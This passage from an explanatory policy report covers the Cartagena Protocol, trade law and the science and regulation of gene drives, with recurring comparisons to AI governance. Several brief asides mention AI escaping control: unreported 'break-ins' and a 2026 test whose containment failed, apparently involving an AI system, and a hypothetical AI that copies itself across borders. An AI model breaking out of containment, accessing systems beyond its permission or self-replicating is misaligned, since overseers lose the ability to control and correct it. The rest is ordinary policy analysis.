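The case for precaution is that a government can reverse a wrongful refusal the following year, but a plant it wrongly admits may spread permanently. Critics reply that refusal also does harm, for example to farmers who lose crops to caterpillars that a modified variety would have resisted. They add that a government protecting its own growers can always cite another unanswered question as a reason to refuse. The duty to give reasons makes such protectionism easier to see. An exporter with new information can ask the government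 to review its decision, but the Protocol otherwise has no routine procedure for an outsider to judge whether the reasons are good.

### Escapes and the shared database

A consent requirement cannot stop an organism that crosses a border by itself, so under Article 16 governments must take measures against unintentional movements, such as ordering a risk assessment before an LMO's first release. If a government knows of a release on its territory that is likely to cause significant harm in countries the organism may reach, Article 17 requires it to notify those countries as soon as it knows. The notice must describe the organism, the quantity and the circumstances, and the government must immediately consult those countries about a response. It owes these duties even to countries outside the Protocol.

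Under Article 17, a government's duty to warn begins only when it knows of the release, and the article contains no separate duty to search for escapes. An emergency rule copied from it would have produced no warning of Anthropic's break-ins until the company had searched its old records and told a government.

These notices go to the Biosafety Clearing-House, an online database that the Protocol created and the convention's secretariat runs. Governments must also post their biosafety laws, summaries of their risk assessments and their final decisions on imports and releases. An official in Kenya can therefore look up how India assessed a similar cotton, which helps a country with few specialists. The database depends on governments entering the information. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2026) noted "numerous instances"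 in which governments had mentioned illegal or unintentional movements in their national reports but had not shared them through the Clearing-House. Twenty-five parties, including Brazil and Romania, had not supplied the contact point that others need to send them an emergency notice.

### How much governments use the Protocol

Governments seldom use the consent procedure. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Analysis of Information for the Assessment and Review of the Effectiveness* (2020) found that only 19 parties, 21% of those that answered, had received a notification about a living modified organism for release during the reporting period. Fifteen had taken a decision on one. Seven parties reported approvals with conditions, two reported approvals without conditions, and two reported prohibitions. The share receiving notifications was 13 percentage points lower than in the same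 countries' earlier reports, but the earlier question had no time limit, which may explain some of the decline.

Trade patterns probably explain much of the procedure's low use. Most modified crops cross borders as food or feed, the procedure covers only first shipments, and several of the largest exporters are not parties. Low use does not show that the rule failed, and the two prohibitions are evidence that some officials have refused consent. But two prohibitions are little evidence of how a consent rule would work for AI models, which companies release every few weeks. The Protocol's 2026 review will add little on this point. The Biosafety Clearing-House's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* lists indicators for laws, staff, risk assessments and reporting, but none that counts notifications or consent decisions.

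The 2020 analysis found large differences in capacity. All reporting countries in the group of western European states and their allies had fully introduced the necessary laws and other measures, compared with 8% in Latin America and the Caribbean and 55% overall. Nearly all countries had permanent biosafety staff, but fewer than half considered the number adequate. In an older survey summarised by IISD, a policy institute that follows environmental negotiations, 66 parties had never carried out a risk assessment of an LMO, and 49 lacked the capacity to respond to an unintended release. For such countries, the rule on silence may be the only part of the procedure that works without further investment.

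Parties have a better record on reporting. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity, 65%, 95%, 92% and 79% of parties submitted the first four national reports, respectively. For the fifth, 119 parties (69%) met the February 2026 deadline, and 135 (78%) had submitted by June.

A 15-member Compliance Committee follows up with governments that fall behind on their obligations. At first, only a party could bring a case, either about its own difficulties or about another party whose conduct affected it. In 2010 the parties also let the committee step in when a national report was missing or revealed problems, according to a meeting note from the Convention on Biological Diversity (2012). The committee can give advice, arrange help and request an action plan. The full meeting of the parties can provide money and training, issue a formal caution or publish the case, but neither body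 can impose a fine.

These mild powers have worked fairly well for getting countries to submit reports. In 2024 the parties cautioned Belize, Libya and Papua New Guinea over missing reports, in a decision published by the Convention on Biological Diversity. Belize and Libya then accepted funding to prepare their reports and submitted them. Papua New Guinea had still not submitted its own by June 2026.

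The committee has had less success in getting countries to pass laws. In June 2026 it was following 18 action plans, and another eight countries had not submitted the plans it had asked for. Six of the eight had ignored repeated requests, and the committee concluded that it had done all it could in writing and would invite them to online meetings. It also acknowledged that the civil servants who answer its letters can draft a law but cannot make a parliament adopt it. The original treaty also left a gap on compensation for damage, which parties addressed in 2010 with the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol.

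### Exporters outside the treaty and the WTO

The Protocol still affects exporters whose governments have not joined it, because importing countries control what crosses their borders. The United States is not a party, so it has no duty under the Protocol to notify anyone if an American company wants to sell the cotton seed in Kenya. The company still has to obey Kenyan law. The Protocol also requires parties to keep their trade with non-parties consistent with its objective.

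The exporting government can respond through trade law. In *EC-Biotech*, a case begun in 2003, the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the European Union had stopped approving modified crops, and that six member states had banned crops the EU had already approved. The EU argued that the WTO panel should take the Cartagena Protocol and the precautionary principle into account when it interpreted trade rules.

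In its 2006 report, the panel declined to take the Protocol into account when interpreting WTO rules. Under the general law of treaties, an interpreter takes account of other rules that apply between "the parties". The panel read this to mean all members of the WTO, many of which had not joined the Protocol. The United States had not signed it, and Argentina and Canada had signed but not ratified it. The panel accepted that it could consult other treaties to establish a word's ordinary meaning, much as it might use a dictionary, but found no need to do so with the Protocol. It also refused to decide whether precaution had become a general principle of international law.

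The EU lost on the main points. The panel held that a general halt in approvals between 1999 and 2003 had caused undue delay, and that the national bans were not based on proper risk assessments. WTO law has its own precautionary rule, which allows provisional measures when scientific evidence is insufficient. A government that relies on this rule must seek better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. The panel found that the rule did not cover the bans, because the EU's own scientific committees already had enough evidence to assess the products. The panel did not rule on whether modified crops are safe, or object to governments requiring approval before sale.

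A refusal under the Protocol can therefore still break trade law, especially if officials have left an application undecided for too long or ignored their own scientists. If officials don't respond to an application, the seed stays out under the Protocol, but the lack of a decision may count as undue delay at the WTO. The Protocol's preamble does not settle the conflict. One clause preserves the parties' existing rights and obligations under other agreements, and the next says this does not make the Protocol subordinate to them.

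A study group of the UN's International Law Commission criticised the panel's reasoning in 2006 because almost no treaty has exactly the same members as the WTO, so on the panel's reading a trade tribunal would hardly ever have to consider environmental agreements. Nor would it have to consider a treaty on AI that some WTO members did not join. The panel left open how it would treat a dispute in which every government involved had joined the Protocol.

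## How does a gene drive spread, and can it be contained?

A gene drive spreads because its carriers pass it to almost all their offspring. Laboratories can contain a drive by combining several safeguards, and biologists are designing drives that should stop spreading on their own. Neither approach is certain to work, and nobody has a proven way to remove a drive from a wild population.

### How a drive copies itself

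Animals have two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and pass on one of the two at random. A new gene that neither helps nor harms its carriers therefore stays about as common as it was at the start. *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* (Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues, 2014) proposed making a new gene spread anyway by using CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that researchers have adapted to cut DNA at a chosen point. A gene drive of this kind contains a gene for Cas9, the enzyme that cuts the DNA, and another for a molecule that guides Cas9 to its target. It may also contain a "cargo" gene, such as one that stops a mosquito from transmitting malaria.

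Biologists call this design a homing drive. In a mosquito it works as follows:

1. A mosquito with the drive mates with a wild one. Their offspring inherit one chromosome with the drive and one without it.
2. In the cells that produce the offspring's eggs or sperm, Cas9 cuts the wild chromosome at the place where the drive sits on the other one.
3. The cell usually repairs the cut by copying the matching stretch of the other chromosome, including the drive.
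4. Both chromosomes now carry the drive, so nearly every egg or sperm does too. The same thing happens in the next generation.

In step 3, the cell sometimes simply joins the cut ends. This usually leaves a small mutation that stops Cas9 from recognising the site. The mosquito's descendants can then inherit a version of the gene that resists the drive.

A short formula shows how fast a drive can spread if it does its carriers no harm, the animals mate at random and no resistance appears. Let q be the drive's frequency, meaning its share of all copies of that stretch of chromosome, and let c be the share of conversions that succeed. A fraction q² of the animals have two copies of the drive and always pass it on. A fraction 2q(1 − q) have one copy. Half of their eggs or sperm would carry the drive anyway, and conversion adds it to a share c of the other half, which makes (1 + c)/2 in total.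 The frequency in the next generation is therefore

q' = q² + 2q(1 − q)(1 + c)/2 = q + c·q(1 − q).

If c is zero, q does not change, as with any neutral gene. With c = 0.9 and a starting frequency of 1%, the result is very different:

| Generation | Drive | Ordinary neutral gene |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 3.6% | about 1% |
| 4 | 12.2% | about 1% |
| 6 | 37.3% | about 1% |
| 8 | 80.2% | about 1% |
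| 9 | 94.5% | about 1% |

A drive can spread even if it harms its carriers. *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive* (Noble, Adlam and colleagues, 2018) reports that a rare drive tends to increase when f(1 + c) is greater than 1, where f is the carriers' reproductive success relative to wild animals and c is the fraction of conversions that succeed. If 90% succeed, f can be as low as 0.53. Natural selection would quickly remove an ordinary gene that nearly halved its carriers' offspring, but this drive would still spread. Biologists can therefore use a drive to shrink a population as well as to alter it.

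### Whole populations died out in cages

The first attempts to suppress malaria mosquitoes with gene drives ran into resistance. In *A CRISPR-Cas9 Gene Drive System Targeting Female Reproduction* (2015), Hammond, Galizi and colleagues built drives that disrupted three genes females need to reproduce. Carriers passed the drives to 91.4–99.6% of their offspring, according to the review *Assessing CRISPR/Cas9 potential in SDG3 attainment*. In a caged population, one of these drives spread as predicted for four generations but declined from the eighth, a sign of resistance, as a team member reported at the *Second WIN International Conference* in 2018.

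The same laboratory then chose a better target, a gene that controls sexual development (Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues, 2018, *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression*). The drive reached all the mosquitoes in the cages within 7 to 11 generations, and egg production fell until the populations collapsed. The target sequence hardly varies within the species, probably because most changes to it leave females sterile. A mutation that blocks Cas9 is therefore likely to leave females sterile too, which would keep it from spreading.

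*Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages* repeated the test with mosquitoes of mixed ages in larger indoor cages, which allowed more natural feeding and mating. The drive eliminated the populations within a year, and no resistance took hold. This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but a cage has no seasons and no mosquitoes arriving from elsewhere. It also holds far fewer mosquitoes than a region of Africa, where a rare resistance mutation would have many more chances to appear.

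### How few escaped animals could start an invasion?

Using a computer model, Noble and colleagues found that a gene drive could invade a wild population even when resistance to it was common. Some scientists had suggested that resistance would prevent such invasions and might even serve as a laboratory safeguard. In the model's main example, half of the drive's attempts to copy itself failed, every failure produced a resistant gene, and the drive cut its carriers' reproduction by 10%. Releasing 10 animals with the drive into a population of 500 still nearly guaranteed an invasion. The drive typically peaked at around a third of all copies of the gene before resistant versions displaced it.

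The researchers then linked five populations of 100 animals each. If one animal moved between populations every two generations on average, the drive was almost certain to reach at least one other population.

One objection to this result is that many species already have some natural resistance. Earlier researchers found resistant variants in wild flour beetles at an average frequency of about 10%. But in the model, more than half of the population's genes had to be resistant from the start to keep the drive's average peak below 10%.

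Another objection is that family size matters, because a small group of escaped animals is more likely to leave no descendants when a few parents produce most of the next generation. In a species with 100 surviving offspring per mating, it takes about 258 escaped animals to match the effect of 10 when family size is ignored. The malaria mosquito has about ten surviving offspring per mating, so the same formula gives about 33 animals. An escape of 33 is less likely than an escape of 10, but still plausible for a laboratory that breeds mosquitoes by the thousand.

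A bigger gap in the model is that it covers only drives that alter a population, whereas the most successful cage experiments used drives that suppress one. A suppression drive might wipe out the local population before any carrier left. The model also omits local ecology and the possibility that laboratory animals mate poorly with wild ones.

An invasion would not necessarily be a disaster. Noble and colleagues thought most laboratory drives would fade without changing an ecosystem, and they worried more about a public backlash that could delay work on malaria. Their figure of ten animals is specific to the model, but the broader finding strongly supports containment, since a laboratory cannot assume an escape will be too small to matter.

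### Layers of laboratory containment

In 2015, 27 researchers who disagreed about which precautions were necessary still agreed that any single one could fail. Akbari, Bellen and colleagues (2015), in *Safeguarding gene drive experiments in the laboratory*, unanimously recommended combining strict safeguards whenever possible. They had four types in mind:

- **Physical:** Staff keep the animals behind barriers such as double doors and air curtains, and kill them before disposal.
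- **Molecular:** The drive's parts are in separate places, or the drive cuts an artificial sequence that wild animals lack.
- **Ecological:** The laboratory is somewhere the species cannot survive or has no wild mates.
- **Reproductive:** The laboratory strain cannot breed with wild animals.

Combining safeguards helps most when they fail for unrelated reasons. If two safeguards each failed to stop one escape attempt in a hundred, and their failures were unrelated, both would fail in only one attempt in ten thousand. A locked door and a cold climate come much closer to this than two locked doors that the same tired employee could leave open. Hammond and colleagues worked behind six doors with card access in London, where the tropical mosquito would struggle to survive outdoors. By contrast, a single misunderstanding defeated the containment of Anthropic's 2026 tests.

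The ecological safeguard is often unavailable where a drive would be most useful. GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026) reports that Tanzanian scientists have built a gene-drive mosquito. Tanzania has both the disease and wild mosquitoes that an escaped insect could mate with, so its laboratories must rely more on the other safeguards. *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool*, a 2018 report by an expert group, recommended doing the first safety work elsewhere, with the participation of African scientists, if a partner country lacked a suitable facility. It also recommended that outsiders check whether laboratories met containment standards.

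### Drives designed to stop

Molecular safeguards can also limit a drive after a deliberate release. New Zealand wants to eliminate rats, possums and stoats by 2050, but *Conservation demands safe gene drive* (Esvelt and Gemmell, 2017) warned that a self-propagating drive could spread beyond the place where people wanted it. Possums, for example, are an invasive pest in New Zealand but a native species in Australia.

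A split drive separates Cas9 from the guide molecule. In a common version, only the part with the guide copies itself, and it can do so only in animals that have also inherited the Cas9 gene. That gene passes to offspring in the ordinary way. If an animal with one copy of it escapes, and the animal and its descendants mate with wild animals, about half of its offspring and a quarter of the next generation will have Cas9, so there are soon no animals left in which the drive can work.

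*Molecular safeguarding of CRISPR gene drive experiments* (Champer, Chung and colleagues, 2019) found that two safer designs, split drives and drives with artificial targets, worked much like standard drives in fruit flies. The parts of a split drive could in principle recombine into a complete drive, but the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine considered this a remote possibility in their 2016 report *Gene Drives on the Horizon*. Laboratories already treat complete and split drives differently. *Assessment of a Split Homing Based Gene Drive* reports that a laboratory at the University of California San Diego kept complete drives in a high-security insect facility and split drives in a basic one.

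A threshold drive spreads only if it starts common enough. Suppose engineered flies and wild flies are equally healthy but cannot produce living offspring together. If engineered flies make up a share p of the population and mate at random, their share in the next generation is p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). A share of 60% rises to 69%, while 40% falls to 31%. The rarer type declines because a larger share of its matings fail. A few escaped engineered flies would therefore soon disappear, and people could reverse a deliberate release by adding enough wild flies.

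The threshold rises above 50% if the engineered flies are less healthy. *Engineered reproductively isolated species drive reversible population replacement* describes cage tests in which such flies were above the threshold at a starting share of 80% and below it at 50%. The disadvantage is cost, since replacing a wild population would require breeding and releasing enormous numbers of insects.

A daisy-chain drive needs fewer animals and has a limited lifespan. *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* (Noble, Min and colleagues, 2019) describes a drive divided into a chain of elements. Element C helps B to spread and B helps A, which carries the cargo, but nothing helps C. As carriers mate with wild animals, C becomes rarer, then B loses its advantage, and finally A does, so the drive stops spreading.

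This assumes that every link works reliably. *Daisy-chain gene drives* (Verkuijl, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) models chains that cut less often, harm their carriers or meet resistance, all of which are likely in practice. Daisy chains were still theoretical in 2020, according to *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines*, a review for the European Food Safety Authority. *Modelling daisy quorum drive* (de Haas, Kläy and colleagues, 2024) presents a model of a hybrid that begins as a daisy chain, so a small release is enough, and later becomes a threshold drive, which is less likely to spill over into other populations.

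### Stopping a drive does not undo it

Resistance may stop a drive, but it does not restore the original gene. Each resistant gene that the drive creates is a mutation that can keep spreading after the drive has gone. In simulations by Noble and colleagues, even a drive with a 15% conversion rate left most of the population permanently altered on average, mainly through resistant genes.

Biologists have also proposed a reversal drive, a second drive that overwrites the first and restores the original sequence in a form that the first cannot cut. This has worked in laboratory yeast. The National Academies pointed out that Cas9 and its guide would remain in the animals' DNA and might cause further damage. A proposed immunisation drive would change the target sequence in animals that the first drive had not yet reached, but it would also leave Cas9 and its guide behind.

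A reversal drive would take time to spread, and the first drive would continue to do harm in the meantime. Nor could a reversal drive restore a population that a suppression drive had wiped out. People could reintroduce the species from captivity, but the ecosystem might take much longer to recover. A promise to reverse a release if something goes wrong is therefore a weak reason for a regulator to approve the release.

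### How advice became rules

Laboratories already had four biosafety levels, which AI companies later imitated. Level 1 is for microbes that do not normally make healthy people ill, and Level 4 is for viruses such as Ebola. The system fits gene drives poorly because it mostly ranks germs by their danger to people. A fruit fly with a gene drive makes nobody ill, but its escape could matter far more than an ordinary laboratory fly's.

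In a 2016 report, the National Academies adapted a World Health Organization scheme for modified mosquitoes into five phases for taking gene-drive organisms from laboratory to release: preparation, laboratory work, confined field tests, staged releases and monitoring afterwards. Researchers set goals in advance, move on only when they have met them, and go back a phase if the results require it. The Academies concluded that gene-drive organisms were not ready for release, and noted in *Gene Drive Modified Organisms Are Not Ready to Be Released into Environment* that nobody had yet carried out an ecological risk assessment of one.

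Phased testing works well for a drug because doctors can stop a small trial, but a field test of a self-propagating drive may not stay small. Noble and colleagues warned that such a test could spread the drive across borders, even from a seemingly isolated island. Phased testing suits self-limiting drives much better. For self-propagating drives, the important decision comes before the first animal goes outdoors, and governments disagree about who should make it.

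None of this advice was binding by itself. Neither is the main US biosafety manual, as Lingenfelter (2026), in *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook*, points out. In the United States, specific requirements for gene drives came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, nine years after Akbari and colleagues gave their advice. Under an NIH notice in the Federal Register (2024), laboratories have had to meet the following requirements since 30 September 2024:

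- They must keep gene-drive organisms at Biosafety Level 2 or higher.
- They need approval from an institutional biosafety committee, which must have at least five members, two of them from outside the institution.
- The committee must have enough expertise, from consultants if necessary, and should assess the possible effects on ecosystems.
- The institution must appoint a biological safety officer.

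The notice also tells researchers to consider whether an experiment might create a drive by accident. It defines a gene drive by its effect on inheritance, so the definition could cover future techniques that do not use CRISPR. NIH did not set fixed risk categories because, as its guide *Biosafety Considerations for Contained Research Involving Gene Drive Modified Organisms* (2024) explains, the technology was too new and its effects too uncertain.

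These requirements are conditions of funding. An institution that takes NIH money must follow them, but a company that does not can ignore them unless another law applies. Journals have even less control, because they can reject a paper only after the experiment is over. Britain's regulations on the contained use of modified organisms, by contrast, apply to every laboratory, whoever pays for the work, and breaking them is a crime.

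NIH now plans to replace its guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft policy that would cover more biological hazards and apply to all such research at any institution with NIH funding. But the policy would exclude modified plants, and it would cover only research with a known or potential risk to human health, so it might not cover a gene drive that endangered only wildlife. NIH intends to put its advice on gene drives in supplementary material.

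The draft would also change how escapes are handled. Laboratories would have to report a loss of containment to NIH if it could put the community at risk, according to the agency's comparison of the old and new rules (NIH, 2026). However, the comparison lists an animal's escape from a Level 1 or Level 2 laboratory as an example of a lower-risk incident, which the institution would deal with itself and report on its website. Since Level 2 is the current minimum for gene drives, an escaped gene-drive mosquito could fit either description, and the laboratory that lost it would be the first to judge which one applied.

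## Should gene drives be banned or judged case by case?

Governments have not banned gene drives. In 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed that a government should consider a release only after a risk assessment and, where appropriate, after asking the communities it might affect. In 2024 the parties to the Cartagena Protocol welcomed voluntary guidance on how to do these assessments. Neither decision gave a country the right to refuse a gene drive that its neighbour wants to release.

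### Whose consent would a release need?

The Protocol requires the consent of the country that receives a shipment, but a gene drive can cross a border without being shipped. Third World Network, a Malaysia-based group that campaigns on biosafety and development, argues that self-spreading organisms will almost inevitably cross borders this way, which undermines existing consent procedures.

Suppose a London laboratory sends Uganda the eggs of a malaria mosquito carrying a self-propagating gene drive, and Uganda plans to release the mosquitoes in a village a few kilometres from Kenya. The shipment needs Uganda's consent. Kenya's rights depend on whether the mosquitoes' flight across the border counts as an intentional movement.

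The consent procedure covers only intentional movements and assumes that an exporter arranges them. On this reading, a mosquito's flight from Uganda to Kenya is unintentional because nobody arranges it, so Uganda must warn and consult Kenya but does not need its agreement. Kenya could then veto imports of cotton seed, but not an insect designed to spread through every population it can reach.

Kenya's lawyers could reply that Uganda foresaw that the drive was virtually certain to cross the border, and that some legal systems treat such foresight as intent. They could also point out that the Protocol requires parties to take appropriate measures to prevent unintentional movements, and that Uganda can hardly claim to be preventing a movement it expects. Both arguments are reasonable, but the Protocol's Compliance Committee can only give advice, and the drive might reach Kenya before it does.

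It would be better to settle the question before the release. The simplest rule would leave the decision to Uganda, whose government answers to its own malaria patients, but Kenyans would then have no say over an insect that is likely to reach them.

Requiring Kenya's consent as well seems fair, but malaria mosquitoes live across much of sub-Saharan Africa, so a self-propagating drive might eventually reach dozens of countries. If 40 governments each had a 95% chance of agreeing and decided independently, the chance that all would agree would be 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. Real governments influence one another, but giving each one a veto would still come close to a ban. If the drive were designed to die out within a few kilometres, Uganda and Kenya might be the only countries affected, and joint consent would be practical.

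The CBD Alliance's *Target 17* (2022), a briefing from a network of civil society groups, calls for gene-drive organisms to be used only with global consent and the free, prior and informed consent of affected indigenous peoples and local communities. Local consent gives the people who will live with the mosquitoes a say. However, a village that refuses a release cannot keep out mosquitoes from the next village, and a household cannot opt out if its neighbours agree. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity would probably decide on global consent, and in practice they decide by consensus. A country without malaria could therefore block a release, while the United States, which is not a party, would have no vote.

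A regional decision looks more workable for a self-propagating drive. Article 14 of the Protocol already allows regional agreements that do not lower its level of protection. Governments in the mosquito's range could agree in advance to decide on releases by a two-thirds majority, for example. An outvoted country might still receive the mosquitoes, but it could first argue its case and negotiate conditions such as monitoring. An AI system that copied itself abroad would also have no exporter to apply for consent. It might reach every region at once, which would make a regional vote much less useful.

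### A moratorium fails and three conditions replace it

The Convention's parties discuss gene drives as part of synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms. They had been discussing the field for six years when the International Civil Society Working Group on Synthetic Biology published *Synthetic Biology and the CBD* (2016). The group's members included Third World Network, Friends of the Earth and ETC Group, which monitors new technologies. The brief described gene drives as an attempt to "re-engineer or eradicate entire species at a time".

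In 2014, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity called for precaution with synthetic biology, including that governments approve field trials of organisms made with it only after a risk assessment. When the parties met in Cancun, Mexico, in December 2016, campaigners called for a moratorium on gene drives. The parties agreed to much less, noting in decision XIII/17, reproduced in the Convention's *Synthetic biology*, that their 2014 call could also apply to "some" organisms with gene drives.

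The dispute resumed in Sharm El-Sheikh, Egypt, in November 2018. African governments opposed a moratorium because they wanted to keep the option of using gene drives against malaria. The day before the meeting closed, Intellectual Property Watch's *Gene editing divides UN biodiversity convention members* (2018) reported that delegates still could not agree, particularly over whether to single out gene editing. The draft they were debating already called for precaution on gene drives.

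The result was decision 14/19, which calls on governments to consider introducing gene-drive organisms into the environment only when:

- someone has carried out a scientifically sound risk assessment of the particular case;
- measures are in place to avoid or minimise harm, as appropriate;
- the consent, or the approval and involvement, of potentially affected indigenous peoples and local communities is "sought or obtained", where appropriate and in accordance with national circumstances and law.

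The conditions also apply to experimental releases, as Third World Network's *Risk assessment and risk management* (2024) points out. The condition on consent is the weakest, because a government could ask a village, be refused, release the mosquitoes anyway and argue that it had "sought" consent. The three conditions also leave out neighbouring governments, so they fall well short of the global consent that the CBD Alliance demands. Decision 14/19, like most decisions of the parties, is not binding.

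### The case for a ban and the case against it

Critics argue that regulators cannot correct a mistaken approval of a gene drive because, as Third World Network points out, nobody can recall one. If a regulator wrongly approves a pesticide, it can withdraw the approval and farmers can stop spraying.

Case-by-case assessment is weaker for self-propagating gene drives because the best evidence would come only after release. Assessors can study a modified crop in a small field before farmers grow it widely, but they cannot test a self-propagating drive outdoors as safely. Cage experiments can show whether the drive spreads, but they reveal much less about which animals depend on the mosquito or which other insects would replace it.

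Critics also distrust some of the technology's promoters. In August 2026, Third World Network warned that commercial and vested interests were still making unverified claims about the benefits of synthetic biology. ETC Group has argued that agricultural companies could use gene drives against weeds and crop pests, which would bring much smaller benefits than preventing malaria.

Supporters reply that a ban would also lead to deaths. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa, according to the World Health Organization. Mosquitoes have evolved resistance to common insecticides. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *Position Paper on CBD additional voluntary guidance materials* (2024) argues that gene drives could provide new tools for health and conservation problems that current methods alone have not solved. The network represents organisations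 that support gene-drive research.

Unlike bed nets, a gene drive could reach remote villages without anyone having to deliver or replace it. Nobody knows how well one would work in the wild. But if it prevented even a tenth of malaria deaths, each year of delay would mean about 60,000 more deaths.

The supporters' other main argument is that the countries with the most malaria should decide, because they would bear most of the consequences whether they released the mosquitoes or not. Because the Convention's parties decide by consensus, a single government could keep a moratorium in place long after the evidence had changed. This is a good reason not to give a veto to countries far from the mosquito's range, but it does not justify leaving the decision to one African government when its neighbours share the disease and the risk.

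The critics' arguments are much stronger against self-propagating drives than against split drives, which need a second gene that soon becomes rare in the wild. A ban on every gene drive would therefore be too broad. Case-by-case assessment suits drives that stop spreading. For self-propagating drives, the countries they could reach should first come to an agreement, because even an excellent risk assessment doesn't replace another country's consent.

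### How long the guidance took

Meanwhile, the Protocol's parties worked for almost eight years on how to assess the risks. The Biosafety Clearing-House keeps a history of that work.

| Date | Step | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Parties ask governments which topics need further guidance | – |
| November 2018 | Parties order a study of gene drives and set up an expert group | 1 year 11 months |
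| April 2020 | The group, after reviewing the study, recommends writing guidance | 1 year 4 months |
| December 2022 | Parties agree and set up a second expert group to write it | 2 years 8 months |
| March 2024 | The second group finishes the text | 1 year 3 months |
| October 2024 | Parties welcome the guidance | 8 months |

Writing the guidance was fairly quick. A contractor prepared an outline, governments and others commented online, and the second group met for only seven days in total. The longest delay came between the first group's recommendation and the parties' next decision, partly because the COVID-19 pandemic postponed their meeting. An expert body with the authority to issue guidance on its own could have saved several years. Guidance on AI produced at the Protocol's pace would describe systems no longer in use.

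The parties asked the second group to focus on mosquitoes. Brinda Dass, a member of the group, told Inter Press Service that this was the nearest-term use, since researchers were already developing gene-drive mosquitoes to fight malaria in Africa (*Biodiversity Meet Suggests New Guidelines on Synthetic Biology Amid Persisting Questions*, 2024).

The group chose a method called problem formulation. Assessors start with something people want to protect, describe how the organism could harm it, and test each step in that chain of events. For the mosquitoes in Uganda, they might ask whether fewer larvae would mean less food for fish and a smaller catch for local fishermen. If the fish's stomachs contained hardly any mosquito larvae, the first step would fail. The method keeps an assessment from becoming an endless list of unknowns, but it can miss a harm that nobody thought of.

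The parties disagreed even about whether to welcome, acknowledge or endorse the finished guidance, and a Convention on Biological Diversity draft from May 2024 left the choice open. They chose "welcomes" in decision CP-11/7, published as the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management* (2024). In the same decision, they invited governments to use the guidance and report how useful it was, and called on them to consider related issues, including the traditional knowledge of indigenous peoples, when deciding on a release.

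The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *Outcome Statement* (2024) called the agreement a turning point. The agreement did shift the discussion from whether to prohibit gene drives towards how to assess them. But the guidance is voluntary, so a government that used another sound method would not break any rule.

### What governments took to Yerevan

The next full meetings took place in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Governments disagreed beforehand about whether the Protocol needed more guidance. A negotiating draft, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management of living modified organisms* (2025), proposed new voluntary guidance for modified fish and microorganisms. Whoever wrote that guidance would have had to take the approach of the gene-drive guidance into account. The draft also asked governments to share their experience of regional agreements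 under Article 14, which could help countries that wanted to decide jointly on a gene drive.

The version of the Convention on Biological Diversity text that went forward to Yerevan included an alternative in square brackets, which UN negotiators put around wording they have not agreed on. Under this alternative, the parties would expand training using existing materials. Third World Network thought it would be a shame for any government to block voluntary guidance that others wanted. There is also a good case for training, since many countries lack people who can apply existing guidance.

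The disagreement over synthetic biology was older. Since 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity had been developing regular horizon scanning, a search for new technologies and their possible effects before they are widely used. In 2024, according to Third World Network, a group made up mostly of countries that grow and export modified organisms wanted to stop this work and concentrate on training and technology transfer. The parties then set up another expert group, whose tasks included identifying the benefits and possible harms of synthetic biology. It met in Montreal in May 2026, according to the Convention's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology* (2026).

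The parties agreed on little afterwards. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), a draft decision from August, left open whether they would adopt an action plan on training and technology or only take note of it. Negotiators had also put the word "voluntary" in brackets, which mark text that is not yet agreed.

The Yerevan conference adopted decisions on risk assessment and synthetic biology before it closed on 31 October. The Convention on Biological Diversity's announcement did not describe their terms or mention a moratorium on gene drives. The 2025 draft on risk assessment would not have created a moratorium, since it mainly proposed further voluntary guidance and technical notes.

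### Where the Protocol falls short

In 2021 the political scientist Florian Rabitz compared the Protocol with the international rules that gene-drive organisms would require. The release in Uganda allows a similar comparison against the treaty's articles.

| What the release would require | What the Protocol provides |
|---|---|
| A say for every country the mosquitoes are likely to reach | Consent for the country receiving a shipment; warning and consultation for the others |
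| An assessment of the mosquito's whole range | National assessments, which governments can share |
| A way to stop a release that breaks the rules | Advice, action plans and formal cautions |
| Rules for every country that might release a drive | Rules for its parties only |
| A way to undo a mistake | A duty to consult on a response |

The 2024 guidance helps mainly with assessment. Strengthening enforcement and giving neighbouring countries a right of consent would probably require an amendment or a new agreement, and a government that wanted to release a drive could decline to join either. Legal reform cannot provide a way to undo a mistaken release; biologists would have to develop one. Until they do, preventing harm depends almost entirely on the decision made before release.

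### Burkina Faso and the IUCN

Conservationists reached a compromise similar to the Convention's. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups, began work on a synthetic biology policy in 2016 and adopted it in Abu Dhabi in October 2025. The policy supports precaution and case-by-case assessment. At the same congress, members narrowly rejected a motion for a moratorium on releasing genetically modified wild species. IUCN votes do not bind governments, but they influence what conservation groups will support and fund. The close vote shows that conservationists are still deeply divided, even though many want new ways to remove invasive species.

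National governments have more direct power. Target Malaria, an international research group that develops modified mosquitoes, had long used Burkina Faso as a centre for its work. In 2019 it released sterile modified males in the village of Bana, and in August 2025 it released another strain. Neither strain carried a gene drive, and both releases had official approval, the first from the national biosafety agency. Activists campaigned against the project, and within weeks of the second release the government sealed the laboratory, ended all of the group's work in the country and ordered the destruction of its mosquitoes.

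The halt weakens the claim that African governments agree on the technology. It also shows that a government can change its mind after a release if the organism cannot sustain itself. The modified mosquitoes would have died out without further releases. If they had carried a self-propagating drive, the government could still have closed the laboratory, but the mosquitoes outside would have kept spreading the drive, possibly into Mali or Ghana.

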